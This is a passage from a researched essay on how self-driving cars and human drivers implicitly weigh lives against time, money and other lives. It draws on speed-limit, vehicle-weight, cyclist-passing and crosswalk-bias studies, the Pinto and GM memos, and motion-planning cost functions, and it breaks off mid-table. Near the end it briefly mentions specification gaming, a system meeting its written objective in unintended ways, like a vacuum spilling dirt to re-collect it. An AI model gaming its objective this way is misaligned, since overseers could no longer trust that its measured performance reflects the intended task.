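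The usual reply is that such a company could harm itself. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a test in 1997. Here, A is the cyclists' setting, B is the passengers' setting, and A-minus is the same as A but slightly more dangerous for cyclists, with no benefit to anyone. The company has no preference between A and B, so it may switch from A to B. It also has no preference between B and A-minus, so it may then switch to A-minus. It ends up with a setting plainly worse than the one it started with, although neither switch went against its preferences.

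*There are no coherence theorems* proposes avoiding this waste by never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. After giving up A, the company would refuse A-minus and keep B. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices ahead, this policy never requires it to act against those preferences. The threat of waste therefore does not show that the company's preferences must be complete. The theorems do not show this either, since Wald's assumes completeness and von Neumann and Morgenstern's has it as an axiom.

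This is a good defence of the company's state of mind, but its cars still have implied weights. Once the company has installed setting B, its cars pass cyclists at particular distances, and the marginal risks at those distances imply a ratio between the weights, as they would for any other car. The company can truthfully say that this ratio does not express its judgement, because it might as easily have chosen A.

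Incomplete preferences can still have considerable structure. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) builds on Robert Aumann's 1962 work to develop an approach in which an agent has a set of utility functions and ranks one option at least as high as another only when all of them agree. McCarthy and colleagues give the example of a person who finds fame and love only roughly comparable. She can't rank one unit of fame against one of love, but she prefers two units of either to one of the other. A company could likewise hold that a cyclist's death counts for somewhere between half and twice as much as a passenger's. That would rule out many of the gaps a car could leave when passing a cyclist, without identifying a single best one.

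A company could also avoid an exchange rate by using a priority order that ranks saving lives above saving time, so that time matters only between equally safe options. This ranking is complete but violates continuity. A car that followed it strictly would never accept any extra chance of a death to save time, however much time it saved, and so could rarely justify making a trip. Engineers who use ranked rules can let the car ignore risks below some threshold, but in setting the threshold they decide how much danger to accept for a faster journey.

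Some weighing remains even without continuity and completeness. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018) shows that the two conditions are linked, since full continuity rules out incomplete preferences. McCarthy and colleagues prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem that needs neither. The planner's ranking still comes from a sum over individuals, but each person's utility may be a matrix of numbers. One outcome is better than another only if it is at least as good on every row, and within a row, later numbers matter only when the earlier ones are tied.

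### Acting on a weight without containing one

A more basic doubt is that "acts as if it had weights" may mean nothing. Grace (2021) argues that any observable behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility. For example, a customer who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back has not necessarily been tricked by the airline, since she may have wanted a short trip. Similarly, the company with two exchange rates might place special value on fast highways.

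The objection succeeds if a utility function can include anything. It is weaker if someone decides in advance which harms to list, such as deaths, injuries and hours lost, and which groups of people to count separately. If the list contains only total deaths and total hours lost, no single weighting fits the company's behaviour, and its engineers can calculate how many extra deaths result. Steps 3 and 4 are therefore substantial claims about a car only relative to a list of harms, which someone has to choose.

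Step 5 does not follow even then. The theorems concern a system's choices, and many different programs can make the same choices. Some do contain weights, such as planners with a cost function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, collisions, fuel and effects on pedestrians among the things such a function may have to combine into a single number.

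Other designs have no cost function. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup braking system for an experimental vehicle in Munich. The system monitors the strip of road that the vehicle's body is about to sweep through, and it can brake because an object occupies the strip or because a predicted collision has become urgent. Usually the evidence has to persist over several consecutive laser scans, so that one noisy measurement does not stop the vehicle, but an object that is already close and blocks enough of the strip triggers the brakes at once. Requiring more scans would reduce needless stops but delay braking for real obstacles. The rule's thresholds affect people's safety, but the rule needs no figure for the harm of hitting a person.

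Of the three meanings of an explicit trade-off, the theorems support only the implied weight, and only for a system that wastes nothing and meets the conditions on convexity, continuity and completeness. Even then, the weight may be a range. The theorems do not show that a car must have an encoded weight, since a rule about laser scans can produce the same behaviour as a formula that assigns a numerical penalty to each collision. They give even less support for a stated weight, since they do not require a company to calculate the ratio its cars imply, let alone publish it.

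## The trade-offs human drivers make without stating them

Few drivers could say how many minutes of their own time would justify a small risk to a stranger. Researchers have instead measured how fast people drive, which vehicles they buy, how much room they leave cyclists and whom they stop for. Anyone can calculate the weights these choices imply, but the calculation assumes that drivers never give up safety without gaining something in return, and they surely sometimes do.

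### Two miles an hour

In 1987 the US government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) estimated that the higher limit raised speeds by about 2 mph, or 3.5 per cent, and the fatality rate by roughly 35 per cent. In the 21 adopting states with complete data, people saved about 125,000 hours of travel time for each additional death.

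To get from these hours to an implied weight, suppose that the states knew the consequences and chose the higher limit anyway. They must then have valued 125,000 hours more highly than one life. Ashenfelter and Greenstone priced the time at the average hourly wage, which works out at about $12.32 in 1997 dollars:

125,000 hours × $12.32 per hour = $1.54 million per death

This is roughly $3 million in 2025 prices, less than a quarter of the US Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million. It is also an upper bound, and the true implied value could be much lower, because a state that would have accepted a death in return for only 50,000 hours would have raised the limit too. Ashenfelter and Greenstone tried to estimate the true value by comparing states that were more and less likely to adopt the higher limit. Their estimates were mostly below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

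The same exchange rate looks far less dramatic on a single trip. Driving 100 miles at 60 mph rather than 58 saves about three and a half minutes. At one death per 125,000 hours saved, the extra speed adds about a 1 in 2.2 million chance that somebody dies.

Legislators chose the limit and drivers chose their speeds, so it isn't obvious whose weighting this is. Probably neither group had seen an estimate of the hours saved per death. Vox describes multiplying the hours saved by average wages as a crude way to judge whether the higher limit was worthwhile.

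Raising the speed limit to 65 mph may not have involved a trade-off. Lave and Elias (1994), in *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, found that the higher limit reduced statewide fatality rates by 3.4 to 5.1 per cent, after allowing for long-term trends, the amount of driving, seat-belt laws and the economy. One of their explanations is that faster interstates attract drivers away from more dangerous roads, so deaths could have risen on rural interstates while falling statewide. In that case, a legislator who counted deaths on every road could save both time and lives by raising the limit, and the decision wouldn't show how many hours they thought a life was worth.

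### Heavier vehicles

The vehicles people buy also affect how risk is divided. *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (White, 2004) estimates that for every million light trucks that replace cars, between 34 and 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists die each year. It also estimates that for each fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involve other people. An earlier version (White, 2002) put this ratio at about 2.5, so its size is uncertain, but both estimates are well above one.

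The danger that heavy vehicles pose to people in other vehicles does not seem to come from their drivers being more reckless. *Pounds that Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2011) examined police-reported crashes from eight states, using each vehicle's identification number to look up its weight. An extra 1,000 pounds on the striking vehicle raised the probability of a death in the other vehicle by 47 per cent. But when two vehicles of equal weight collided, heavier pairs were no more likely to produce a death than lighter ones. If heavy vehicles attracted drivers prone to severe crashes, those collisions should have been deadlier.

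A buyer has little financial reason to take the extra danger into account. Anderson and Auffhammer point out that drivers are liable only if they were negligent, and that few could pay the full cost of a death. When they wrote, 44 US states set the minimum injury insurance for drivers at $25,000 per person or less.

Extra weight in the heaviest vehicles endangers people in other cars and gives the buyer almost no added protection. *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025), from the US insurers' road-safety institute IIHS, compares driver deaths per million registered vehicle years (one vehicle registered for one year). For a car below the average weight of 4,000 pounds, an extra 500 pounds meant 17 fewer deaths among its own drivers and at most one more among drivers of the cars it hit. For a pickup above that weight, the same increase meant at most one fewer death among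 its own drivers and seven more among drivers of the cars it hit.

Someone who knew these figures and bought the heavier pickup purely for protection would be treating their own life as at least seven times as important as another driver's. But most buyers don't know the figures, and many want the pickup for other reasons. David Harkey, the institute's president, says the conventional wisdom among American drivers is that an even bigger vehicle must be even safer. A buyer who believes this has overestimated the protection, so the seven-to-one ratio partly reflects that mistake.

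The ratio can also change without buyers becoming more considerate. In 2011–16, car occupants were 90 per cent more likely to die in crashes with SUVs weighing more than 5,000 pounds than in crashes with other cars. By 2017–22, the difference was only 20 per cent. IIHS attributes much of the improvement to manufacturers, who aligned the front ends of SUVs with the crumple zones of cars and strengthened the cars.

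*Do sports utility vehicles and light truck vehicles cause more severe injuries* (Robinson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies of crashes that injured pedestrians or cyclists. According to the science magazine Cosmos, the review found that SUVs and light trucks were 44 per cent more likely than passenger cars to kill the pedestrian or cyclist they hit, and 82 per cent more likely if the victim was a child.

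### The gap beside a cyclist

The psychologist Ian Walker fitted a bicycle with a hidden ultrasonic sensor and rode it for 320 km in Salisbury and Bristol. *Drivers overtaking bicyclists* (Walker, 2007) reports the gaps that drivers left in 2,355 overtakes. Walker varied his distance from the edge of the road and whether he wore a helmet. Drivers passed closer when he wore a helmet, and also when he rode further out. Buses and heavy goods vehicles passed closest on average, and he was hit once by a bus and once by a heavy goods vehicle.

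When Walker cycled a metre further out, drivers moved out by 73 cm on average, so they adjusted for most of the change. This doesn't really support his conclusion that, to a first approximation, a driver follows the same path wherever the cyclist is.

For another 281 overtakes on a single road, Walker sometimes wore a long wig. Drivers left over 14 cm more room when he looked like a woman from behind. Walker suggests that they may have been polite, seen women as more fragile, noticed something unusual or expected a woman to ride less predictably. The extra room therefore may not mean that drivers put a higher weight on women's lives. A driver who values every cyclist equally would still give more room to one who seemed likely to swerve.

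The helmet result has the same ambiguity. Drivers may have thought that a helmet would make a collision less harmful, or that a cyclist wearing one was experienced and so less likely to cause a collision. Walker could not tell which. As with a car that brakes late, the behaviour alone does not show whether the driver saw less danger or cared less about it.

Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, disputed whether the helmet mattered. They reanalysed Walker's data, allowing for vehicle size, city and distance from the kerb, and still found that drivers passed helmeted cyclists 5.8 cm closer on average. But they argued that only close passes are dangerous, which they defined as those under one metre. About 5.2 per cent of passes were this close with a helmet and 4.1 per cent without. After the adjustments, this difference could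 easily have been due to chance.

Walker's side replied in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers* (2019) that dividing the passes into close and not close discards most of the information, leaves too little statistical power and makes the result depend on an arbitrary limit. Olivier and Walter's results support the last point, since the helmet effect was statistically significant at limits of 1.5 and 2 metres. The reply is more convincing about average behaviour, where both sides found a small shift. It is still unclear whether the shift causes any injuries, because only 13 of the 2,355 passes were closer than 75 cm.

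A later experiment casts doubt on the idea that drivers judge a cyclist's skill. Walker, Garrard and Jowitt, in *The influence of a bicycle commuter's appearance on drivers' overtaking proximities*, analysed 5,690 overtakes of one commuter, who picked one of seven outfits at random each day. Drivers left about the same room for a rider in racing clothes as for one whose vest said "Novice Cyclist". The casual outfit, the only one without a helmet, made no significant difference either.

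Only one outfit, a vest that mentioned the police and warned that the cyclist was filming, changed the average gap. A similar-looking vest with "POLITE" in place of "POLICE" had no such effect, so visibility alone is a poor explanation. Some drivers probably left extra room because they thought someone might hold them to account, and they evidently could have done the same for cyclists in the other outfits.

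### Stopping for pedestrians

*Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2014) tested whether drivers in Portland, Oregon, treat black and white pedestrians differently. Three black and three white men of similar build, all in their twenties and dressed identically, took turns waiting at a marked crossing without traffic lights. In 88 usable trials, an average of 2.02 cars passed a black pedestrian before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for a white pedestrian. Black pedestrians waited an average of 9.79 seconds, and white pedestrians 7.40 seconds.

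The first driver to arrive stopped for 48.8 per cent of black pedestrians and 55.6 per cent of white ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap came from later drivers. Two or more cars passed before a driver stopped in 45.2 per cent of trials with a black pedestrian and 22.2 per cent of trials with a white one. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers may copy the car in front.

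Each group had only three men, so some of the difference might come from how one man stood or looked at drivers. The experiment also measured courtesy rather than compliance with the law, since Oregon required drivers to stop only once a pedestrian had stepped into the road. Still, a longer wait can lead people to cross when it is less safe.

*Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017) describes a similar experiment in Las Vegas, with one black and one white woman. At a crossing in a high-income area, drivers were more likely to keep going when the black woman was already in the road than when the white woman was. There was no significant difference in a low-income area. The experiment is weak evidence about race in general because it included only one woman of each race, but driving on while someone is in the road is more dangerous than failing to stop for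 someone on the kerb. TREC, the transport research centre at Portland State University, reports few differences by race or gender in a further Portland study, at an unmarked crossing where hardly any drivers stopped for anyone.

Few of the Portland drivers would probably have defended letting a pedestrian's race affect whether they yielded, and many may not have known that it did. Goddard and colleagues think the bias was more likely unconscious than deliberate, because drivers had to decide quickly amid many distractions, but their experiment could not distinguish the two. In Insurance Journal's *Black Pedestrians at Higher Risk Than Whites at Crosswalks* (2017), Coughenour, who worked on the Las Vegas study, similarly says that drivers often decide very quickly whether to yield, so any bias is probably unconscious.

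### Preference, habit or mistake

Drivers have even less time just before a crash. A surprised driver typically needs a second or more to start braking, and at 50 km/h the car travels about 14 metres in one second. In the Tempe crash, the human operator of Uber's test car took hold of the steering wheel less than a second before impact and did not start braking until after it. Nobody could infer from these reactions how the operator valued a pedestrian's life. Drivers mostly determine the risk earlier, through their speed, their distance from other people and whether they are watching the road.

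Those earlier choices may not express values either. A driver may go at 60 mph because everyone else does, or buy a heavy pickup because they wrongly believe it offers more protection. Some drivers who pass very close to a cyclist may never have noticed the cyclist. In Walker, Garrard and Jowitt's experiment, 1 to 2 per cent of drivers came within 50 cm whatever the cyclist wore, which would fit inattention. But that is only about 8 to 16 passes for each outfit, too few to rule out a moderate effect of clothing.

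The objection that human behaviour is all error goes too far, though. The drivers who responded to the police vest noticed the cyclist and were able to leave more room. People who buy large vehicles to protect their families care about those families, even if they misjudge the benefit. But the measurements cannot separate such concerns from the mistakes and habits mixed in with them. An implied weight calculated from average behaviour therefore describes how risk falls on people, but is poor evidence of how drivers think it should fall.

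This matters when engineers tell a car to drive like a person, because the instruction can mean several things. The car could base the gaps it leaves on observations of human drivers, as Dolgov and Urmson suggested, but it might then also copy the drivers who left Walker 14 cm less room when he wasn't wearing his wig. If it learned from recordings of drivers at crossings like the one in Portland, it might stop less readily for black pedestrians, even though no engineer had included race as a factor.

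Engineers could instead copy the amount of risk that drivers accept, but the car might then drive quite differently from a person. Suppose that a person takes one second to react and a machine takes 0.2 seconds, and that both then slow by 7 metres per second every second. The person can stop from 50 km/h in about 28 metres, and the machine can stop in the same distance from about 66 km/h. At those speeds, both would stop in time if a pedestrian stepped out 35 metres ahead. If the pedestrian stepped out only 5 metres ahead, the person would hit them at 50 km/h and the machine at about 64 km/h. Engineers who wanted to match human risk would therefore still have to decide which pedestrians to compare.

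A third possibility is to copy what drivers would do if they were attentive, well informed and free of prejudice. Most people would probably prefer this, but no sensor on a bicycle or observer at a crossing can record it. Engineers who remove speeding, close passes or racial differences from the data must decide which parts of human driving are mistakes, and they cannot decide that from the driving data alone.

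## Why drivers, companies and governments avoid stating the trade-off

An engineer who removes examples of cars passing close to cyclists from a self-driving car's training data is deciding how much room the car should give cyclists. The company could publish and defend that decision, but few companies would want to. Legislators raise speed limits without saying how many deaths they would accept, and drivers hardly ever discuss the risk they impose on strangers. Much of this silence is self-interested, but part of it can reasonably be defended on moral grounds.

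Nobody asks drivers to explain the risks they take, and drivers may not think they are taking any. Nearly every driver believes they are above average, according to *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, an essay in the magazine Noema by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026). Someone who thinks that crashes happen to worse drivers will probably not see an extra five miles an hour as a danger to anyone. A driver who did see the danger would be unwise to admit after a crash that saving two minutes had seemed worth the risk, because that would help the other side's lawyer.

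### Lives against money

Companies and governments employ people to calculate risks, so they can't plead ignorance as easily as drivers can. They may have good reason to fear how others would react to the calculation. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that nobody may trade it for ordinary goods or even compare it with them. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another.

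In one of their experiments, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. Some people read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others read that he made it only after long thought. They then rated him on several scales, which the researchers combined into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

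| Robert's choice | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny rather than keep the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Kept the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saved Johnny rather than the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Saved the other boy rather than Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Participants thought better of Robert for deliberating at length when he was choosing between two boys, but worse of him when he was choosing between a boy and money. Even when he saved Johnny, they were more than twice as outraged if he had hesitated.

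A self-driving car's software involves both kinds of choice. The penalty for delay trades lives against time, while the gap the car leaves beside a cyclist mostly trades the cyclist's life against the lives of people in oncoming cars. If the result carries over to roads, a company has more to fear from publishing the delay penalty than from publishing the gap, and it can't claim to have set the penalty without thinking.

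However, the taboo varies between people and with how a trade-off is described. In another of the experiments, the sale of votes or body organs outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but hardly bothered libertarian students. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, adds that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. A company could say, with some truth, that its delay penalty prevents rear-end crashes by stopping the car from dawdling. If people's outrage at a number depends on how it is described, that outrage is weak evidence that the number is wrong.

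### The Pinto memo and the jury

Carmakers also have a famous example of what can happen to a company that writes such a number down. According to Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), Ford waited eight years to make cheap improvements to the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could leak and burn after a rear-end crash. The magazine blamed an internal cost-benefit analysis that put a dollar value on human life. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) printed the sums:

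benefits: 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 burned vehicles × $700 = $49.5 million

costs: 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137 million

The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that much of the usual story was wrong. According to the trade publication WardsAuto, he found that the memo covered American vehicles in general, dealt with rollovers rather than rear-end crashes, and did not consider what Ford might pay in lawsuits. Ford wrote it for regulators. The heading that Mother Jones printed above the calculations refers to a rollover test.

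Schwartz also questioned whether the Pinto was unusually dangerous. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports his figures of 7.0 fatal crashes involving fire per million Pintos each year, against an average of 7.3 for small cars. The Pinto's overall death rate was also slightly below average for its class. But a separate Ford analysis put its death rate in rear-end fires about 22 per cent above that of comparable cars. The correction therefore shows that Ford didn't use the memo to decide where to put the tank, but it doesn't show that the tank was safe. In 1978 the US road-safety regulator judged the fuel system defective, and Ford recalled the car.

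Accounts differ on where the $200,000 figure came from. WardsAuto says Ford put a value on life because regulators did. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), the economist W. Kip Viscusi traces the figure to what courts typically awarded a victim's estate. Such awards mainly replace lost income, so Viscusi thinks they greatly understate what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. A value of about $690,000 per death would have reversed the memo's conclusion.

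Viscusi had earlier tested whether better numbers would protect a company. In the experiment, first reported in Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis*, 489 adults eligible for jury service considered a case about a carmaker that had declined to change an electrical system. In the scenarios below, the change would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per death prevented. Participants said whether they would award punitive damages (a punishment on top of compensation for the victims) and, if so, how much. The last two rows come from a follow-up with 206 people.

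| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 per life, the sum courts had paid each victim's family | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million per life, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, which the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
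| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the regulator's method received the largest penalty, even though that method supported its decision. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million served as an anchor, a starting figure that participants felt they had to exceed to send a message.

The explanation in the last row seems encouraging, but it also changed the facts by telling participants that the company had chosen other design changes that might save more lives for less money. They may have been rewarding better conduct, or responding to a choice that now weighed lives against other lives. The participants also answered a questionnaire, whereas a real jury hears both sides and deliberates.

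In a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun calls the result unsurprising after the controversy over Ford's decision to reject an $11 change to each Pinto. Schwartz had corrected that version of the story nine years earlier. If MacCoun is right about the cause, carmakers are being penalized partly because of a mistake about one memo.

Real verdicts fit the experiment. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, later cut to about $1 billion, after a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu burned six people. The plaintiffs relied on a 1973 GM memo that valued a life at $200,000. Another jury ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million after a boy died when a minivan's rear door opened in a crash. A stronger latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling.

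Hindsight makes such sums look worse. Before the crash, the company was comparing 50 cents with a tiny probability of a death, but the jury compares it with a dead child. The jury never sees the people whom the design has protected. Viscusi quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote in an escalator case that an injured passenger "presents himself as a person, not a probability".

Viscusi suspects that carmakers stopped doing cost-benefit analyses of safety because of these cases. When GM recalled cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014, the 315-page report of its internal investigation mentioned no safety studies of the switch, and the company had told staff to avoid the word "defect". Viscusi admits nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits caused this. At the official value of $9.1 million per life used at the time, the 13 deaths GM acknowledged came to $118 million, more than the estimated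 $100 million cost of a recall, so a cost-benefit analysis would have favoured fixing the switch.

### What buyers and headlines allow

Even a company that was safe from juries could lose customers by saying that its cars would sacrifice passengers to save more people. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers. It fell to 19 for a car that minimised deaths, when participants imagined that they and a companion in the car, such as a relative, would die.

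Participants wanted other people to ride in the cars that minimised deaths. Regulation is a common remedy when everyone prefers that others make a sacrifice, but here it was unpopular. Among 393 people in the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and his co-authors warn that a rule requiring cars to minimise deaths could therefore increase deaths overall if it delayed the adoption of safer cars.

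These surveys are good evidence that a company would lose sales by advertising that its car might kill its owner. They are much weaker evidence that it would lose sales by publishing an ordinary passing gap, which might change a passenger's chance of dying by one in several billion. The scenarios made every death certain, and almost no participants could have ridden in a driverless car in 2015. People who hail a robotaxi today are also buying a single ride rather than a car, and may never think about its software.

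In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, Mercedes-Benz's manager of driver assistance and safety systems, told Car and Driver at the Paris motor show that a car that could be sure of saving one person should save that person. He added, "Save the one in the car." According to WGBH's *Carmakers question the future of the automobile the driver and the industry* (2016), a Car and Driver reporter remarked that carmakers had until then avoided saying who lives and who dies.

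*Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016) reported von Hugo's reason, which was that if a car sacrificed itself for bystanders, no one could know what would happen to them next. Someone who valued every life equally might sometimes agree, since a near-certain rescue of a passenger can be worth more than a small chance of saving a pedestrian. The headlines turned his remark into a ranking of passengers above pedestrians.

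Within days Daimler, the parent company, told reporters that the press had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words. Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* had printed nearly the same words and said that the company's safety executives had spoken to the magazine, so a misquotation seems unlikely, though the press may have left out context. Daimler's statement, printed in full in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, said that no programmer or automated system had the right to "weigh the value of human lives" and promised the highest possible level of safety for all road users.

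Jalopnik thought that either choice would hurt Mercedes. A luxury brand that put its own customers first would sound monstrous, and one that put pedestrians first would be telling buyers that their car might kill them. Daimler's answer avoided both problems, but it can't guide a car that is passing a cyclist while another car approaches. Daimler had withdrawn a stated priority, but the way any of its cars drove would still imply how much weight each person's safety was given.

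### Agreement without a stated aim

Legislators answer to voters, who may be no kinder than juries. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argued that when societies must ration life-saving goods, they look for methods that hide the conflict between rationing and their belief that life is priceless. For example, a committee that gives no reasons can decide who receives a scarce treatment without announcing that some lives matter less. Once people notice a pattern in the committee's decisions, the method loses its appeal and society tries another.

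Roads work similarly. Legislators set a speed limit, drivers choose how closely to follow it, and courts compensate some of the victims. None of them has to decide how many deaths to accept. The US Department of Transportation does publish its value of a statistical life, but in guidance for analysts.

Software may make this kind of silence harder to maintain. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, argue that having to make objectives explicit may expose trade-offs that policy had obscured. Diane Coyle, an economist at the University of Cambridge, develops the point in *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, published by Brookings. Policies are often compromises between people with different goals. For example, people who want prison to punish and people who want it to rehabilitate can agree on the same sentencing guidelines.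 Coyle argues that a machine-learning system needs a precise objective, so whoever automates the decision has to settle what the compromise left open.

The best political argument for leaving some trade-offs unstated is that people can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. A city council might agree that cars should give cyclists 1.5 metres of space even though one member wants to protect cyclists, another wants calmer traffic and a third hopes to discourage driving. If the council first had to agree on how many minutes of delay a cyclist's life is worth, it might never agree on a distance, and cyclists would be worse off.

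But the argument does not show that a driverless car forces anyone to state how they weigh lives. Engineers can give a network the precise objective of matching recorded human driving without specifying anything about deaths. The council's 1.5 metres is also precise enough for software. A machine needs an instruction, and people can often agree on one even when they disagree about the reasons for it.

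Coyle's example of British exam grades shows the danger of leaving an aim unstated. When the pandemic stopped exams, an algorithm adjusted the grades teachers had predicted, largely to match each school's past results. It marked down many strong pupils at schools with a poor record but spared small classes, which are common in private schools. The government wanted to prevent grade inflation but had not said so publicly beforehand. If it had, Coyle writes, statisticians might have warned of the consequences. After a few days of uproar, the government went back to the teachers' predicted grades.

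### Respect for the people at risk

A moral argument also supports Daimler's claim that nobody is entitled to weigh lives. Tetlock and colleagues draw on the idea that some relationships rule out certain comparisons. A parent who puts a price on a child has failed as a parent, even if no sale follows. In their phrase, "To compare is to destroy." On this view, a company that assigns a number to a cyclist's death wrongs the cyclist even before the car is driven.

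The argument is persuasive against ranking people by their supposed worth, and Germany forbids software to weigh personal characteristics such as age. It is less persuasive against stating how much risk a car may impose on anyone it passes. A company that refuses to make the comparison still has to decide how much room its cars leave when passing a cyclist, and the cyclist is in the same danger whether or not an engineer has calculated the risk. Many cyclists would probably feel more disrespected by a company that never calculated it than by one that did.

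### A reaction and a plan

A driver who swerves into a cyclist to avoid a child has a good excuse for not explaining the trade-off, because there was no time to consider it. People reasonably judge such a driver by whether he or she was sober, attentive and driving at a sensible speed.

A driver who swerves can say there was no time to think, but a company can't say that about its software. Uber's engineers settled on a one-second delay before emergency braking well before the Tempe crash, when they had time to consider the consequences of that delay at 70 km/h. The car has only a moment to act, but its designers may have had years, and they can run the same emergency thousands of times in simulation. Their decision also becomes a policy for every child the fleet will meet, whereas the driver is deciding about only one.

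Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan go further and say that cars must include rules for unavoidable crashes even if such crashes never happen. That is too strong, because a planner with general penalties will produce some manoeuvre even in a crash nobody had imagined. Its designers could fairly say they had never chosen that outcome, but they would still have to explain the penalties and, if the case was foreseeable, why they had not tested it.

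Drivers settle most of the risk before any emergency, when they have time to think, so the excuse of having no time applies to little of human driving. They leave those choices unstated mostly out of habit, which is tolerable partly because each driver affects few people.

One of Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's surveys suggests that the public also expects more of a planner. The 376 participants judged a sacrifice about equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm made it, but they were more willing to have the law enforce it for algorithms than for human drivers. Even for algorithms, average support for legal enforcement was below the midpoint of the scale.

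Slotkin regards this kind of difference as a dangerous double standard. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic signals because they were sending confirmation requests faster than remote staff could respond. Videos spread, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and none crashed. Crashes involving human drivers kill about 115 Americans on an average day, and these deaths rarely lead to hearings. Slotkin cites Waymo figures showing that its cars have 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads, and argues that people die when unreasonable demands delay such cars.

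He is right that it makes little sense to reject a car for causing a tenth of the harm that human drivers cause. If publishing a weighting led to the same kind of panic, a company could argue that its silence saves lives. But someone can welcome Waymo's safety record and still ask why its cars were designed to stop and wait for confirmation, which kept them from crashing but held up other people during a blackout. A human driver couldn't usefully answer such a question, but Waymo explained afterwards that the cars had followed a failsafe.

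### Numbers that nobody can challenge

The strongest reason to ask for such answers is that people can find mistakes in a number they can see. The 1973 GM memo concluded that preventing all fuel-fed fires was worth only $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs in the Malibu case said that moving the tank would have cost $8.59. Viscusi redid the calculation at $7 million per life and got a benefit of $77 per car. Prices roughly quadrupled between 1973 and 2000, so inflation explains some of the difference, but the change would still have been worth making. GM's engineers could have learned this in the 1970s if outsiders had been able to check the memo, but it came out in court, after people had been burned.

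Viscusi proposes giving companies legal protection for their risk analyses, so that liability depends on what they decided rather than on whether they analyzed the risks. This would remove one reason companies avoid stating the trade-off, but a company could then do a careless analysis at little risk to itself unless an outsider could read the numbers.

*Limits of value transparency in machine learning* distinguishes three ways in which values enter such systems, and argues that disclosing them afterwards suits only the first, the way developers formulate the problem. The second is inductive risk, the choice of how much evidence is enough when errors can do harm, as when a car brakes for something that may be a person or a plastic bag. The third is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its written objective in a way nobody intended, like a robot vacuum cleaner that spills dirt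 to collect it again. A company could publish every penalty in such a system's objective in good faith and still mislead the public about how much danger its cars create.

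## Putting numbers on harms in motion planning

Engineers who use a cost function have to choose its penalties, even if no one outside the company sees them. A patent that Google applied for in May 2012, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), contains one of the few worked examples from the industry. It describes a driverless car stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. The car could move into the left-hand lane for a better view, at some risk. Its computer assigns each possible bad event a magnitude for its severity and multiplies this by the event's probability.

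| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
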